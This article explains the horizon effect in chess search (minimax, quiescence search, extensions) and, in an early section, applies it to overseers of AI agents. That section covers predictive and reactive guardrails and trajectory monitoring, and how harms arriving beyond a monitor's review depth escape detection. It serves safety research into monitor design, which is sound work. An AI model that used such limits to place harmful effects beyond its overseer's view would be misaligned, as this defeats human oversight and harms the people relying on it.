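# The Horizon Effect: Harms That Fall Beyond an Overseer's Search Depth

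## Search trees, depth limits and the two parties

The horizon effect is an error in decision procedures that look only a limited number of steps ahead. If an action's bad consequence arrives just past the last step examined, the procedure scores the action as though the consequence did not exist, and may prefer it to a better one. Hans Berliner coined the term in 1973 for chess programs that inserted delaying moves until an unavoidable loss lay beyond the depth of their search. A similar problem now arises in AI safety. AI systems built on language models carry out long sequences of actions on computers, and a person or a second system checks those actions before they happen but looks only a limited distance ahead.

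Chess is the cleaner of the two settings, and most of the vocabulary comes from it.

### Game trees and minimax

A game tree shows every possible line of play from a given position. That position is the root, and each legal move is a branch to a new position, which branches again for each of the opponent's replies. A move by one side is called a ply, a word that Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, traces to Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper on machine learning. Chess players usually count a turn by each side as one move, so a search "three moves deep" in the older literature covers six plies.

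To choose a move from such a tree, a program needs a rule about what the opponent will do. The usual rule is minimax, which Shannon (1950) worked out for chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. The program gives each position at the far end of the tree a number, which is higher the better White stands. It then works backwards, assuming that Black will pick the branch with the lowest number and White the branch with the highest, and gives each earlier position the number of the branch picked. Shannon drew an example with three White moves and three replies to each. Black's best replies left White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. The rule values each move by what White gets against Black's best reply, even if a careless opponent might choose a worse one.

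### The depth limit and static evaluation

A chess program would play perfectly if it followed every branch to checkmate or a draw, but the tree is far too large, so the search stops at a chosen depth limit. Most positions at the limit are unfinished games, so the program uses a static evaluation, which scores a position without searching the moves that follow. Helmert (2026), in *Board Games*, tells students to score a position at the limit as if the game had ended there.

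Shannon's static evaluation counted a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. It subtracted half a point for certain kinds of weak pawn and added a tenth of a point for each available move. Helmert also describes a newer method, in which a neural network learns to predict the result from features of the position. Either kind of evaluation has to stand in for all play beyond the depth limit, so Shannon wanted it to reflect advantages likely to outlast the lines the machine calculates. A badly placed pawn tends to stay badly placed, so the score handles it tolerably. But the score also counts a queen that the opponent can take on the next ply, and Shannon warned against scoring a position in the middle of an exchange.

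Let e(s) be the static evaluation of a state s, always from White's side, and let V_d(s) be the value of s when the program can search d plies further.

- If d = 0, or the game is over at s, then V_d(s) = e(s).
- If White is to move at s, then V_d(s) is the highest value of V_(d−1) among the next states.
- If Black is to move at s, then V_d(s) is the lowest value of V_(d−1) among the next states.

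Each application of the rule uses one ply until d reaches zero. This is the horizon, where e replaces the rule. Sources count depth differently. Stanford University's course slides *Games* lower d only after the opponent's turn, so a depth of 2 there means four plies here.

### A tree where depth changes the choice

Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and each side has two options at every later turn. Four plies then lead to sixteen final positions. The invented scores below are in pawns.

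| Position after two plies | Static evaluation there | Final scores, White's first option | Final scores, White's second option | Value worked back from ply four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Black's first reply | +3 | −5, −2 | −4, 0 | −4 |
| A, Black's second reply | +4 | +2, +5 | +3, +6 | +3 |
| B, Black's first reply | +1 | +1, +4 | +2, +3 | +2 |
| B, Black's second reply | +2 | 0, +2 | +1, +5 | +1 |

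With d = 2, the program uses only the static evaluations after two plies. Black's better reply leaves White at +3 after A and +1 after B, so V_2 is +3 and the program plays A.

With d = 4, the program starts from the final scores instead of those static evaluations. In the top row, Black has the last ply, so White's first option is worth −5 and the second −4, and White chooses −4. The other rows work the same way. One ply earlier, Black chooses between −4 and +3 after A, and takes −4. After B, Black chooses between +2 and +1, and takes +1. V_4 is therefore +1, and the program plays B.

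Both searches use the same position and the same rule. The +3 may have been an accurate count of the pieces after two plies, but it was a poor guide to the next two. The deeper search can fail in the same way, since it rests on sixteen static evaluations, any of which could mislead as badly as the +3 did. According to course slides from UMass, the quality of the evaluation matters less the deeper in the tree it is applied. That seems a fair rule of thumb for chess, but, as Stanford University notes, a depth-limited search carries no guarantee about the size of its error.

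### What depth costs

If every position offers b options, a search of d plies ends in b^d final positions, called leaves. Doubling the depth therefore squares the number of leaves. With b = 10, there are 1,000 leaves at depth 3 and 1,000,000 at depth 6.

Chess has an average of about 35 moves per position, according to Marsland. Shannon assumed 30, which gives roughly a thousand possibilities for each pair of plies and about a billion positions after six plies. A machine that scored one position every microsecond, a speed he thought very optimistic, would need more than sixteen minutes to choose a single move at that depth. He estimated that there are 10^120 possible lines in a game of forty moves a side, and the same machine would take over 10^90 years to search them all and choose its opening move.

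Alpha-beta pruning reduces this work by skipping any branch that provably cannot alter the result, such as the remaining replies to a move once one reply has shown it to be worse than another available move. If the program tries the best move first at every position, the number of leaves falls from b^d to about twice b^(d/2), for even d. In the example with b = 10 and d = 6, that means 1,999 leaves instead of a million. The program can therefore search roughly twice as deep for the same amount of work. In the UMass slides' example, a program that examines 10,000 positions a second for 100 seconds covers a million positions, which takes a pruned chess search to about depth 8, or four moves by each side.

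Faster hardware deepens a chess search only slightly. With 35 moves per position, a computer a hundred times faster can search a little over one ply deeper without pruning, and between two and three plies deeper with ideal pruning. Every chess search therefore stops early and relies on a static evaluation of the positions where it stops.

### One program, or a planner and an overseer

In a chess program of this kind, a single procedure generates the lines, scores them at the horizon and plays the one that scores best. When the program plays A in the example above, its own error worsens its position. No other party proposed A, and no part of the program had calculated the −4.

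Checking an AI system's plans involves two parties. The planner, which is the AI system, proposes a sequence of actions. The overseer, which may be a human, a model or a fixed procedure, approves, rejects or scores the proposal. The review depth is the number of future steps that the overseer examines, together with their consequences. An overseer with a review depth of two, using the same static evaluation as the chess program, would also rate A above B. The planner's own search depth is separate from the review depth. The planner may have searched two steps ahead or four, or it may have arrived at A through training, with no explicit search. The overseer's approval would be the same in each case.

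Often the overseer sees one candidate action at a time and has to accept or reject it, so it never compares A with B. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, includes an overseer of this type. A separate model, called a guardrail, receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the agent's proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If the label is unrelated or unsafe, the action is not executed, and the agent gets a short explanation and proposes another action from the same state. The guardrail's procedure includes no explicit forecast of later states, so any foresight has to come from what the model has learned in general about which actions cause trouble.

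Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, call such checks reactive and describe a case they expect a reactive check to miss. An agent that has to get a software project running changes the Python version in the computer's base environment. The project runs, and the change looks like a harmless upgrade. But package managers and critical services on the machine depended on the old version. They break, and repair may mean reinstalling the system. The approved action causes this harm, but the harm comes later than anything on the screen at the moment of approval.

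The proposed remedy is a predictive guardrail, which forecasts the later effects of a proposed action and can block the action or send it back. A language model predicts the next state of the screen and, separately, the action's effect on the task as a whole, such as an obstacle that the agent could not undo. The model then lists the safety policies that these outcomes would violate, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk score. Actions that score at or below a set threshold may go ahead. If no candidate qualifies, the agent receives guidance and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

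*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement in general form. A predictor takes the current context, a candidate action, the safety constraints and a horizon h. It predicts whether the future state will be risky and which constraints the agent will break, and gives a reason. A gate then admits the action or returns it for revision, which gives the overseer a veto. The paper also tests a looser version in which the planner receives the forecast but may ignore it, so the overseer has no veto.

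The predictor can reach horizon h in two ways. It can forecast one step at a time, using each predicted outcome to judge the next, much as a chess program follows a single line of moves. Or it can jump, judging the risk at step h directly without predicting the steps in between. Chen and colleagues chose to avoid long step-by-step forecasts because predicted states drift away from what would really happen. A jump avoids that drift and the computation needed for the intermediate steps. But it depends almost entirely on one judgement, which makes it more like a better static evaluation than a deeper search.

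Even jumping takes a lot of computation when the overseer does it for every action. Zhao and colleagues counted tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. With the gate in place, the average task on digital workflows took about 850,000 tokens, 6.3 times the 135,000 it took without any prediction. On simulated household tasks the ratio was about 3.2. These ratios include the forecasts and the planner's revisions, but exploring a branching tree of futures would take more tokens still.

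Set-ups differ a good deal in how separate the two parties are. In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues used the same underlying model as both planner and predictor, though they also ran tests with different models. A shared model probably has the same blind spots in both roles, which makes the set-up more like the chess program misled by its own search. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead treats the planner as untrusted from the outset. A separate predictor estimates the downstream risks of the planner's candidate outputs and rejects any whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

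### Looking forward and reading back

All of these overseers judge an action before it happens, but much practical oversight of AI agents reviews what the agent has already done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then added monitoring of whole trajectories, meaning the full run of an agent's actions, before restoring access on a limited basis. According to OpenAI, checking whether each action was allowed was no longer enough, and the overseer also had to consider "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

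Users seem to be moving the same way on their own, from approving actions beforehand to watching the agent work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including sessions with its coding agent Claude Code. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users tend to stop approving each step and let the agent run, for more than forty minutes in the longest sessions, but they interrupt more often when something looks wrong.

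Backward monitoring can detect a harm that has already occurred without needing a forecast. It can also catch a pattern spread over many steps, each innocent by itself. However, it cannot stop a step that the agent has already taken, which matters most when the step is irreversible. It can be combined with forecasting, as in the guardrail that Chen and colleagues built, which uses the most recent steps of the task as part of the input to its forecast. But a longer record does not add to the review depth, and a monitor with a complete record may still not look ahead at all. In the Python case, a complete log just after the upgrade would show a successful version change and a project that now runs.

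## How the horizon effect arises in chess programs

Chess programs hardly improved between 1968 and 1973. Richard Greenblatt's program at MIT had reached a rating just below the median for human tournament players, and no program since had reliably done better. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, argued that the programs' design prevented them from being extended to master strength. One basic weakness was the horizon effect. Programmers had run into examples since the early 1950s, and one was calling it the "Ostrich Effect" in 1971, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect*, but nobody had fully explained its causes. Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives the full analysis.

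### What the final score leaves out

A chess program assigns each line a score by static evaluation at the depth limit. It compares lines only by these scores, so for the program, as Berliner writes in his thesis, "anything that is not detectable at evaluation time does not exist".

His simplest illustration is a position with equal material in which the side to move can take the other side's queen. A count of the pieces gives a level score, although one side is about to win the game. Suppose a program searches one ply and then counts pieces. If taking a rook with its queen leads to such a position, and no other move levels the count, the program will take the rook and then lose its queen to the opponent's reply.

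Most programs of the time guarded against this blunder by running a further search, of captures only, where the main search stopped. This was an early form of quiescence search. In the version Berliner describes, the program tries every sequence of captures from the final position and changes the score if the side to move gains by starting one. This would find the loss of the queen straight away, but it does not help with his main example.

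### The trapped bishop

It is White's move, and a black pawn on b5 is attacking White's bishop on a4. (The letter gives the column, from a on White's left to h, and the number gives the row, counted from White's side.) The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then pushes a second pawn from c5 to c4, and the bishop has no escape. Friedel (2020) retells the example in modern notation in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* and remarks that any human player can see at once that the bishop will be lost. The program in the example runs a three-ply main search, then the capture search.

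The program first tries the retreat. Bishop to b3, pawn to c4 and any White move use up the three plies, and the capture search then finds that Black wins the bishop. White could use the third ply to take the pawn on c4, which would leave White a pawn ahead if the program only counted material at that point, but the capture search finds that the pawn on b5 recaptures. So the program keeps looking for a better move.

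The program considers advancing a white pawn from e4 to e5, where it attacks a black knight on f6. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, an acceptable result for White. Black does better to take the advanced pawn with the pawn on d6. White then uses the third ply to retreat the bishop to b3, and the main search stops. No sequence of captures wins the bishop from here, because Black must first push a pawn to c4, which is not a capture. The program therefore scores the line as the loss of a single pawn and plays it.

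After Black takes the pawn, the program searches again and still finds the threat of c4. It can delay the threat again by taking a black bishop on d7 with White's rook. A knight then takes the rook, and White's bishop retreats to b3. This sequence again uses up three plies. Giving up a rook for a bishop loses less material than losing a bishop for nothing, so Berliner expects the program to do this next.

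The table below works through the example using Shannon's values, in which a rook is worth 5, a bishop 3 and a pawn 1. All scores are relative to the starting position, and the last column assumes that Black wins the bishop without further delay.

| White's turn | White's choice | Program's score | Result once the bishop falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Retreat the bishop at once | −3 | −3 |
| First | Push the pawn, then retreat | −1 | −4 |
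| Second | Retreat the bishop at once | −4 | −4 |
| Second | Give the rook for a bishop, then retreat | −3 | −6 |

At each turn the program picks the move with the higher score, which is actually the worse move. The count is rough, because if White gets a pawn for the bishop, as in the line where it captures on c4, it loses two points instead of three, and the second choice becomes a tie. Berliner had seen programs make this mistake for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

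This is the negative horizon effect. The chess programmer Hyatt (2006) explains in *What is horizon effect?* that the delaying moves are usually ones that force a reply. A player in check has to deal with the check, even if they could otherwise capture the opponent's queen. Each check therefore uses up two plies, and enough checks will push the loss of the queen past the horizon. A capture that calls for a recapture works the same way. Hyatt recalls a game from an early computer tournament in which one program had apparently won a piece, worth three pawns, but had to give it back. It could postpone this by giving up a pawn, and so seemed to stay two pawns ahead. It did the same on the next move, and eventually it ran out of pawns and still lost the piece, which turned an even trade into a lost game.

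### Gains that do not last, and gains taken too soon

The same mechanism can make a position look better than it is even when there is no loss to postpone. Berliner called this the positive horizon effect and thought other researchers had largely overlooked it.

In one of his examples the search runs to five plies. A white knight would stand well on e5, in the centre of the board, but Black can drive it away by pushing a pawn to d6. If White moves the knight there at once, the search includes the pawn push, and the program finds no lasting improvement. So it chooses a line in which White captures a pawn, Black recaptures, White captures a rook, Black recaptures, and the knight reaches e5 on the fifth ply, where the search stops. No capture at that point changes anything important, and the program does not test whether the knight can stay, so the score gives White full credit for it. After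 White's first capture and Black's reply, the horizon moves two plies further and the program finds the pawn push. By then White has exchanged a pair of pawns for the sake of a knight move that does not work, and cannot undo the exchange.

Sometimes a chess program takes a real gain in a poorer form because the better form lies too far ahead. Berliner gives a position in which White has a pawn on d6, two steps from becoming a queen. With a search of three plies, the program advances the pawn at once. Black has to give up a knight to stop it, so White wins material but may then have to force checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. White could have moved the bishop to e5 and then to d4 first. Black cannot prevent this, and the pawn then becomes a queen without Black being able to give up the knight for it. But the two bishop moves take up the first and third plies, so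 the pawn cannot become a queen until the seventh ply at the earliest. The program advances the pawn too early because a gain beyond the horizon adds nothing to the score.

### Two sets of rules in one search

Berliner traced the negative effect to a difference between the main search, which can consider any type of move, and the capture search, which considers only captures. In the bishop example, Black's decisive move is always the push to c4. If White retreats at once, the push comes on the second ply, and the main search includes it. If White first gives up the pawn, the push comes on the fourth ply, where the program considers only captures and therefore misses it.

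Each search is correct by its own rules. The main search finds that the push to c4 wins the bishop, and the capture search finds that no capture wins it after the sacrifice. The 1973 paper therefore attributes the error to an interaction between the static evaluation and the rules for ending the search. In his thesis, Berliner extends this explanation to any program that combines a maximum depth with this sort of quiescence procedure.

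The program generates thousands of lines and plays the one with the highest score. If a few of those scores are too high because a loss has dropped out of the count, the error pushes those lines towards the top of the ranking, so the program does not need to look for the gap. A wider search may make this more likely, because it covers more lines that might contain a suitable delay. Programmers often describe this as a kind of deception. Berliner describes the program as fooling itself, and Hyatt writes that the search "uses" the horizon to hide unpleasant things, though he puts the verb in quotation marks. Nothing in the program corresponds to a wish to hide the bishop's loss, since it only maximises a score that leaves the loss out.

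A small model shows when a delay will look worthwhile. Suppose that:

- the main search covers d plies;
- White cannot avoid a loss of L points, but the loss enters the score only if the main search covers at least k plies;
- each delaying move, together with the reply it forces, takes two plies;
- n such delays cost C points in all.

The delays move the loss past the horizon if k + 2n > d. The program then scores delaying as −C and not delaying as −L, so it delays if C < L. In the bishop example, d is 3 and k is also 3 (the retreat, the push to c4 and any White move). One delay raises k + 2n to 5, so the score for delaying includes the loss of a pawn but not the loss of the bishop.

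Once the players have made the delaying move and its reply, the loss is again k plies away and the program repeats the comparison. The pawn it has already given up is gone under either option, so it doesn't affect the choice. The program takes into account only the material it would lose by delaying again, so it can end up losing far more in total than the bishop was worth.

The diagnosis also applies to the knight on e5, since the program would have rejected the plan if the search after the fifth ply had allowed Black's pawn push. It does not really apply to the pawn on d6, where Berliner says the search is hardly to blame. The program lacks the knowledge that a gain it has found might be available in a better form, and a five-ply search would still miss the right plan.

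If a difference in rules causes the negative effect, applying the same rules throughout the search should remove it. Berliner said it would, and he built a program, CAPS-II, to search this way. Following every legal move until the position settled would have taken far too long, so CAPS-II had to be much more selective. It followed between 1.5 and 3 moves per position on average and regularly searched ten plies deep, when the best programs of the day managed about five. It solved tactical problems that those programs could not, but it failed others that a shallow search of every move would have solved, and it did not play a good complete game. The experiment shows that a program can search without a fixed boundary between two sets of rules, though with considerable drawbacks. It does not show that searching this way improves play.

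### Searching two plies further

Greenblatt had already given his own program, described in *The Greenblatt chess program* (1967), a safeguard that needed less computation. According to Berliner, whenever the search found a new best line, the program extended that line by two plies to check whether its advantage would last. A group at Northwestern University used the same method.

Extending the search solves the bishop example. The program finds the line with the pawn sacrifice, scores it at −1 and searches it two plies deeper. In those plies Black pushes to c4 and White makes some reply, after which the capture search finds that Black wins the bishop. The program now scores the line at −4, which is worse than retreating immediately, so it drops the sacrifice.

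The safeguard works here because Black needs only one preparatory move before the capture. Suppose Black needed two, perhaps one to bring a pawn up and another to attack the bishop with it. The two extra plies would cover the first move and White's reply. The capture search would then start before Black had attacked anything, find no winning capture and leave the score unchanged. Berliner thought few people noticed this weakness because programs still played at a level where threats of two moves were rare. Such threats would matter more against stronger opponents. He concluded that programmers could not deal with the effect adequately "by merely shifting the horizon".

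*Giraffe* (2015), which presents a much later chess program, gives the more general reason that there will always be a horizon, however deep a program searches. That is true, but it doesn't settle how much damage the effect does at great depth. In the model above, the program needs one more delay for every two plies added to the search. A deeper search removes the error if the program runs out of delays or would give up more by delaying than it would through the loss itself. Otherwise the program can still make the first sacrifice, now as part of a longer line in which it gives up more.

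A position of Marsland's, reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki, shows how long such delays can continue. White's bishop attacks Black's queen along a diagonal. Black has four pawns that can step into the bishop's path one after another, and the bishop takes each in turn. A search of eight plies may end with four pawns lost and the queen apparently safe. A search of two plies would make the same mistake after losing one pawn, so the six extra plies do not stop Black from playing the first pawn move. In the model, k is 1 here, and four delays of two plies each raise it to 9, so a search of nine plies would find the loss, provided that Black had no other delays to add.

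Later experience suggests that Berliner was right about the principle, but that depth still helped a great deal. In 1998 the programmer Amir Ban, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, still considered general depth a poor way to limit the damage, and thought that exposure to the effect usually held programs back more than their depth did. In 2006 Hyatt wrote that the effect was still there but much less obvious, because programs searched to enormous depths and had better rules for extending particular lines. Friedel returned to a position from 1983 in which many programs had thrown away a win by giving up four pawns to save a rook. A modern engine won it easily with only a thousandth of a second per move. Modern engines differ from the old ones in both depth and search rules, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

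### Finding a threat and missing one

People often use "horizon effect" for any mistake that a deeper search would have prevented. Hyatt objects to this usage because every program will sometimes face a threat too deep for it to find. In the sixteen-position example earlier, the two-ply search never reached the −4, so that loss did not affect its choice. In Berliner's examples, by contrast, the program finds the loss or gain in its main search but responds to it badly.

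Berliner treats lack of search depth as a separate problem from the horizon effect. His example is a combination that starts with a queen sacrifice and forces checkmate on the tenth move, 19 plies in all, which a former world champion played while facing twenty opponents at once. A program that searches five plies cannot find it. But the program does not play a bad move to keep the combination out of its search, and a deep enough search of the right moves would solve the problem completely.

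The trapped bishop shows how different the two errors can be. With a one-ply main search, the program would find nothing wrong with the retreat to b3, because Black's push to c4 would lie outside its search. It would then lose the bishop, which it was going to lose anyway. With three plies, it finds the push and gives up a pawn as well, so the deeper search does more harm, at least on that move.

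In 1983 Friedel used this against a commercial chess computer, the CC Sensory 9. His king stood on g2, next to a trapped black knight on h1. Taking the knight would have lost the game, because Black's king and pawns were too strong, so he moved his king to f3. The computer could now have won by bringing its own king forward, but its search showed that White would return to g2 and win the knight. It gave up a pawn to delay this, then later a second, and without those pawns it could no longer win. Friedel writes that if his king had stayed on g2, the computer's search would have shown too soon that the knight was lost whatever it did, and the computer would have ignored the knight and won. He needed a threat that the computer would find but could still postpone.

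## How chess programs reduced the effect

Chess programmers reduced the horizon effect in two ways. Where the main search stops, they replaced the static evaluation with a small further search that runs until the position settles. Within the main search, they let some lines run deeper than others. Both methods still search every move to some minimum depth. UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), a set of lecture notes, points out that the advantage of this full search is that it includes odd-looking lines of play that fit within the horizon.

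### Searching until the position settles

Shannon sketched a test of whether play had settled, to keep a program from scoring positions in the middle of an exchange. A position failed if a less valuable piece attacked a more valuable one, if a piece had more attackers than defenders, or if certain checks were available. The program would follow each line until a position passed, but always for at least two moves and never for more than about ten. According to Marsland, Turing called positions that passed such a test "dead". They are now usually called "quiet", meaning that no large change is pending and a static evaluation can be trusted.

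Quiescence search turns this idea into an algorithm. The simplest form has no separate test for quietness. The side to move can either stop and accept the static evaluation, or make a capture and continue. With e(s) as the static evaluation from White's side, the procedure is:

```
function Q(s):
    best = e(s)                        (the "stand pat" score)
    for each capture available at s:
        value = Q(position after the capture)
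        if White is to move:  best = the higher of best and value
        if Black is to move:  best = the lower of best and value
    return best
```

The main search uses Q(s) in place of e(s) when it reaches depth zero. "Stand pat" is a poker term for keeping the cards one has, and the procedure needs this option because chess players rarely have to capture. Suppose White's only capture at the horizon is to take a defended pawn with the queen. Without the stand pat score, the procedure would have to make that capture and score the position as if White had lost the queen, although White could play a different move.

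The Chess Programming Wiki's *Quiescence Search* gives the example of a program without this search whose last considered move is a queen taking a pawn. The program stops before the reply, in which another pawn takes the queen. If the position was level beforehand, e(s) after the capture is +1 on Shannon's values, so the program rates the capture above a quiet move that keeps the score at 0.

With the quiescence search, Black can stand pat at +1 or take the queen, which brings the score to 1 − 9 = −8. If White cannot take back, Black takes the queen and the main search receives −8. If a white rook can take the pawn that captured the queen, White does so rather than stand pat at −8, and the main search receives −7. One or two extra plies correct a score that was wrong by eight or nine points, so the program does not take the original pawn.

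UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999) notes that the procedure needs no depth limit because captures run out. Each side has only fifteen pieces and pawns to lose besides the king, so a run of captures cannot last more than thirty plies. The search is also narrow. If every position offers three captures, four plies of captures add 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 positions to each position at the horizon, while four plies of all 35 legal moves would add more than 1.5 million. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the work further. If the stand pat score is high enough that the opponent would have avoided the position, the search returns without trying any captures.

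According to Marsland, some commercial programs did well without even this much searching. They directly calculated what each side would win or lose in an exchange. For an exchange on a single square, this takes little more than listing the attackers and defenders and adding up the pieces in the order they would be captured.

### Threats that capture nothing

The stand pat score assumes that the side to move has at least one quiet move that maintains the score. A fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, breaks this assumption. Suppose the main search ends just after a black knight has attacked both white rooks, with material level and no captures available to White. White stands pat, and the search returns a score of 0. But White can save only one rook, and Black takes the other. Marsland says that the quiescence searches of his time handled forks and threats of checkmate badly.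 The trapped bishop described earlier is lost for a related reason, because Black's decisive pawn push captures nothing.

A capture search also settles only the material part of the score. In another of Berliner's examples, White can exchange pawns on the edge of the board and then put a rook on the column the exchange opens. A three-ply search ends there, and an evaluation that rewards control of open columns gives White credit for it. Black then puts a rook on the same column, and most of the advantage disappears. White should have placed the rook first and saved the exchange for a better moment, because Black could not prevent it. A capture search at the horizon would not expose this mistake.

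Berliner concluded that the only full cure was "quiescing all parameters used in any terminal evaluation function", which means searching until everything that counts towards the score has settled, including the placement of rooks and knights. That is a demanding standard, and even Berliner's own program, CAPS-II, dealt only with material.

The natural response is to include more kinds of move in the quiescence search. Marsland describes a range, from the moves of one complicated exchange up to all captures and all replies to check. Ideally, he writes, the search would also include selected checks and the advances of pawns close to promotion, but programs often examined these only in endgames, where there was less to compute. Checks can force a decisive result, but they don't use up pieces as captures do, so UC Irvine warns that a search that includes them can continue forever. A program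 that includes checks therefore needs a separate limit on them, which creates another horizon.

Don Beal's generalised quiescence search, published in 1990, uses the null move, an imaginary turn in which a player passes, instead of a fixed list of move types. As Marsland puts it, the method assumes that nothing is worse than not moving. White's score after passing is therefore a lower bound on what White can achieve, and Black's option to pass likewise gives an upper bound. The search continues until the bounds meet. Because the method needs only legal moves and an evaluation, it applies to games other than chess. The method fails in zugzwang, where every available move makes the player's position worse. The ordinary stand pat score has the same weakness.

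### Extra plies for checks and recaptures

Extensions lengthen lines in the main search, where the program considers moves of every type. Marsland describes a common rule that adds one ply to a line for each check it contains. Programs have used similar rules for recaptures and for pawns that come within a step of promotion. Some add only a fraction of a ply. In an example from the Chess Programming Wiki, a pawn this close to promotion adds a full ply in the main line but half a ply in a line that is unlikely to matter.

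The model of delaying moves from the previous section shows why these rules help. In that model, n delays hide a loss that takes k plies to find if k + 2n > d, where d is the search depth. If the program adds one ply for each delay, the depth along that line becomes d + n, so the condition becomes k + n > d. With k = 3 and d = 8, hiding the loss takes three delays without the extension and six with it. If the program adds a ply for both the delaying move and the reply, the condition becomes k > d, so delays of this kind can't hide a loss that the search would otherwise have found.

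This protection covers only the delays that the rule recognises. In the bishop example, White's second delay gives up a rook for a bishop and Black recaptures, so a recapture extension applies. White's first delay is a pawn push that neither checks nor captures. Black takes the pawn, which isn't a recapture, so neither a check extension nor a recapture extension would reveal the loss of the bishop.

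Extensions can also make a search run too long. If every check adds another ply, a long series of checks keeps the search going without using up its depth. Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, allows extensions only while a line is shorter than twice the search's nominal depth.

### Singular extensions

Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1990), in *Singular Extensions*, described a way to add selective depth without a list of forcing moves. The program uses its own search results to identify a move that is much better than all the alternatives, and then searches that move more deeply. In outline:

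1. The search finds a promising move m with value v.
2. The program searches the other moves to a reduced depth, to find out whether any of them reaches v − M, where M is a chosen margin.
3. If none does, m is singular and the program searches it again with extra depth.

Suppose a player has just lost a bishop and can recapture for a score of 0, while the next best move scores −2.8. With a margin of one pawn, the recapture is singular. If a second way of recapturing scores −0.3, neither move is singular. The test takes less computation than a full search of the alternatives because it only checks whether they reach a threshold, and Marsland notes that proving a move inferior takes less work than finding its exact value.

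A program can apply the test along the line of play it predicts for both sides, and also where a single reply refutes an opponent's move. In both places the program's conclusion depends on one move and fails if that move fails a little further on, so extra search is worthwhile there. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Singular Extensions* reproduces a similar theoretical argument that a uniform search goes wrong because it puts too little effort into critical lines.

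The test finds many forced replies that a list would omit, but it misses cases where a threat leaves the opponent with two equally good replies. Neither reply is singular, even though every other reply loses, so a series of such threats can still push a loss past the horizon.

The evidence on how much singular extensions helped is mixed. ChipTest, a program built at Carnegie Mellon University, won the 1987 North American computer championship, and many people credited its speed. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) argued that the extensions were probably the main reason, and reported that they added little computation to the search. Anantharaman later evaluated several extension methods in his doctoral thesis, part of which appeared as an article in 1991. He reportedly found that singular extensions gave no net benefit, because the work of detecting singular moves roughly cancelled the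 gain from searching deeper. A direct comparison of methods is better evidence than a tournament title, which depends on a handful of games.

A restricted version seems to have done better. In 2009, Stockfish 1.6 began testing only moves that its transposition table, a store of results from positions already searched, had marked as strong. Because the table supplies the candidate move, the program has to search only for rivals. The chess programmer Larry Kaufman thought this change was probably the main reason Stockfish 1.6 was so much stronger than version 1.5.

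Campbell and Hsu went on to build IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It typically examined 20 to 40 billion positions before choosing a move. With 35 legal moves per position and ideal pruning, that would be enough to search every line to about 13 plies. Deep Blue instead used part of its search for selective extensions, which follow some lines deeper than others. Its designers worried that a single wrong evaluation among billions could decide the move, and they used the extensions to reduce that risk. Deep Blue was also very fast, so its victory doesn't show how much the extensions contributed.

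### Berliner's two proposals

Berliner suggested two cures for the negative horizon effect. One was to use the same set of rules throughout the search, as in CAPS-II. The other was to keep a description of every bad effect that the main search finds and look for those effects again in the quiescence search.

In the bishop example, the program would record the threat of Black's push to c4 when it first tried retreating the bishop. When it later reached the line with the pawn sacrifice, the quiescence search would try that push as well as the captures. It would find that the bishop is still lost and score the line at −4 instead of −1.

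This proposal suits Berliner's version of the problem, because the main search has already found the loss that the program then tries to delay. It also adds far fewer moves than admitting every quiet move would. But it depends on describing the threat at the right level of generality. If the program records only that a pawn on c4 attacks a bishop on b3, it will miss the same idea elsewhere on the board. If it records that pawns can trap bishops, it will have to check for this in a great many harmless positions.

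CAPS-II included a "Causality Facility" that could produce such descriptions. It used a description of the damage found in part of the search to work out its cause, then restricted the search to moves that might be a remedy. Berliner counted this among the more significant results of his thesis.

Ordinary chess programs store threats in a simpler way. Under the killer heuristic, which Marsland describes, a program typically stores the two moves that have most often refuted other lines at the same distance from the root, and tries them first. The push to c4 could easily be one of them. Trying these moves first speeds up pruning, but it doesn't add a quiet move to a search limited to captures.

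A change to Stockfish in November 2025 comes closer to what Berliner had in mind. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025), a page on a site that tests development versions of Stockfish, explains the change. The transposition table sometimes held a decisive score (a forced win or loss) for a position, but if no depth remained, the program passed the position to the quiescence search, which ignored that score. Stockfish now keeps at least one ply of main search in these cases. The fix covers only decisive results, but it addresses the fault Berliner described in 1974, in which a fact known under one set of search rules was lost under the other.

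### Friedel's test positions

In the 1980s some programmers began making their programs search suspicious lines a few plies deeper, and it became harder to trick the programs into wasting material. The programmers did not always explain what they had changed, so Friedel devised positions to find out. He describes them in *Darkness on the Horizon (2)* (2020).

In one of them, from 1983, White has a pawn heading for promotion. Black can win by ignoring it and bringing the king forward. Several programs instead tried to stop the pawn by giving up their own pawns, one after another, to White's bishop. In the line Friedel gives, Black loses six pawns this way, the last just after it has become a queen, and White can then force checkmate. A modern engine with a tenth of a second per move finds the winning king moves.

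A second test shows that a correct answer can mislead the tester. Friedel gave one of the best table-top computers of 1983 a study by Leonid Kubbel, in which White appears lost but can win by sacrificing a knight. The winning line ends in checkmate on the eleventh ply, deeper than computers could then search. After about an hour and a half, the computer chose the sacrifice.

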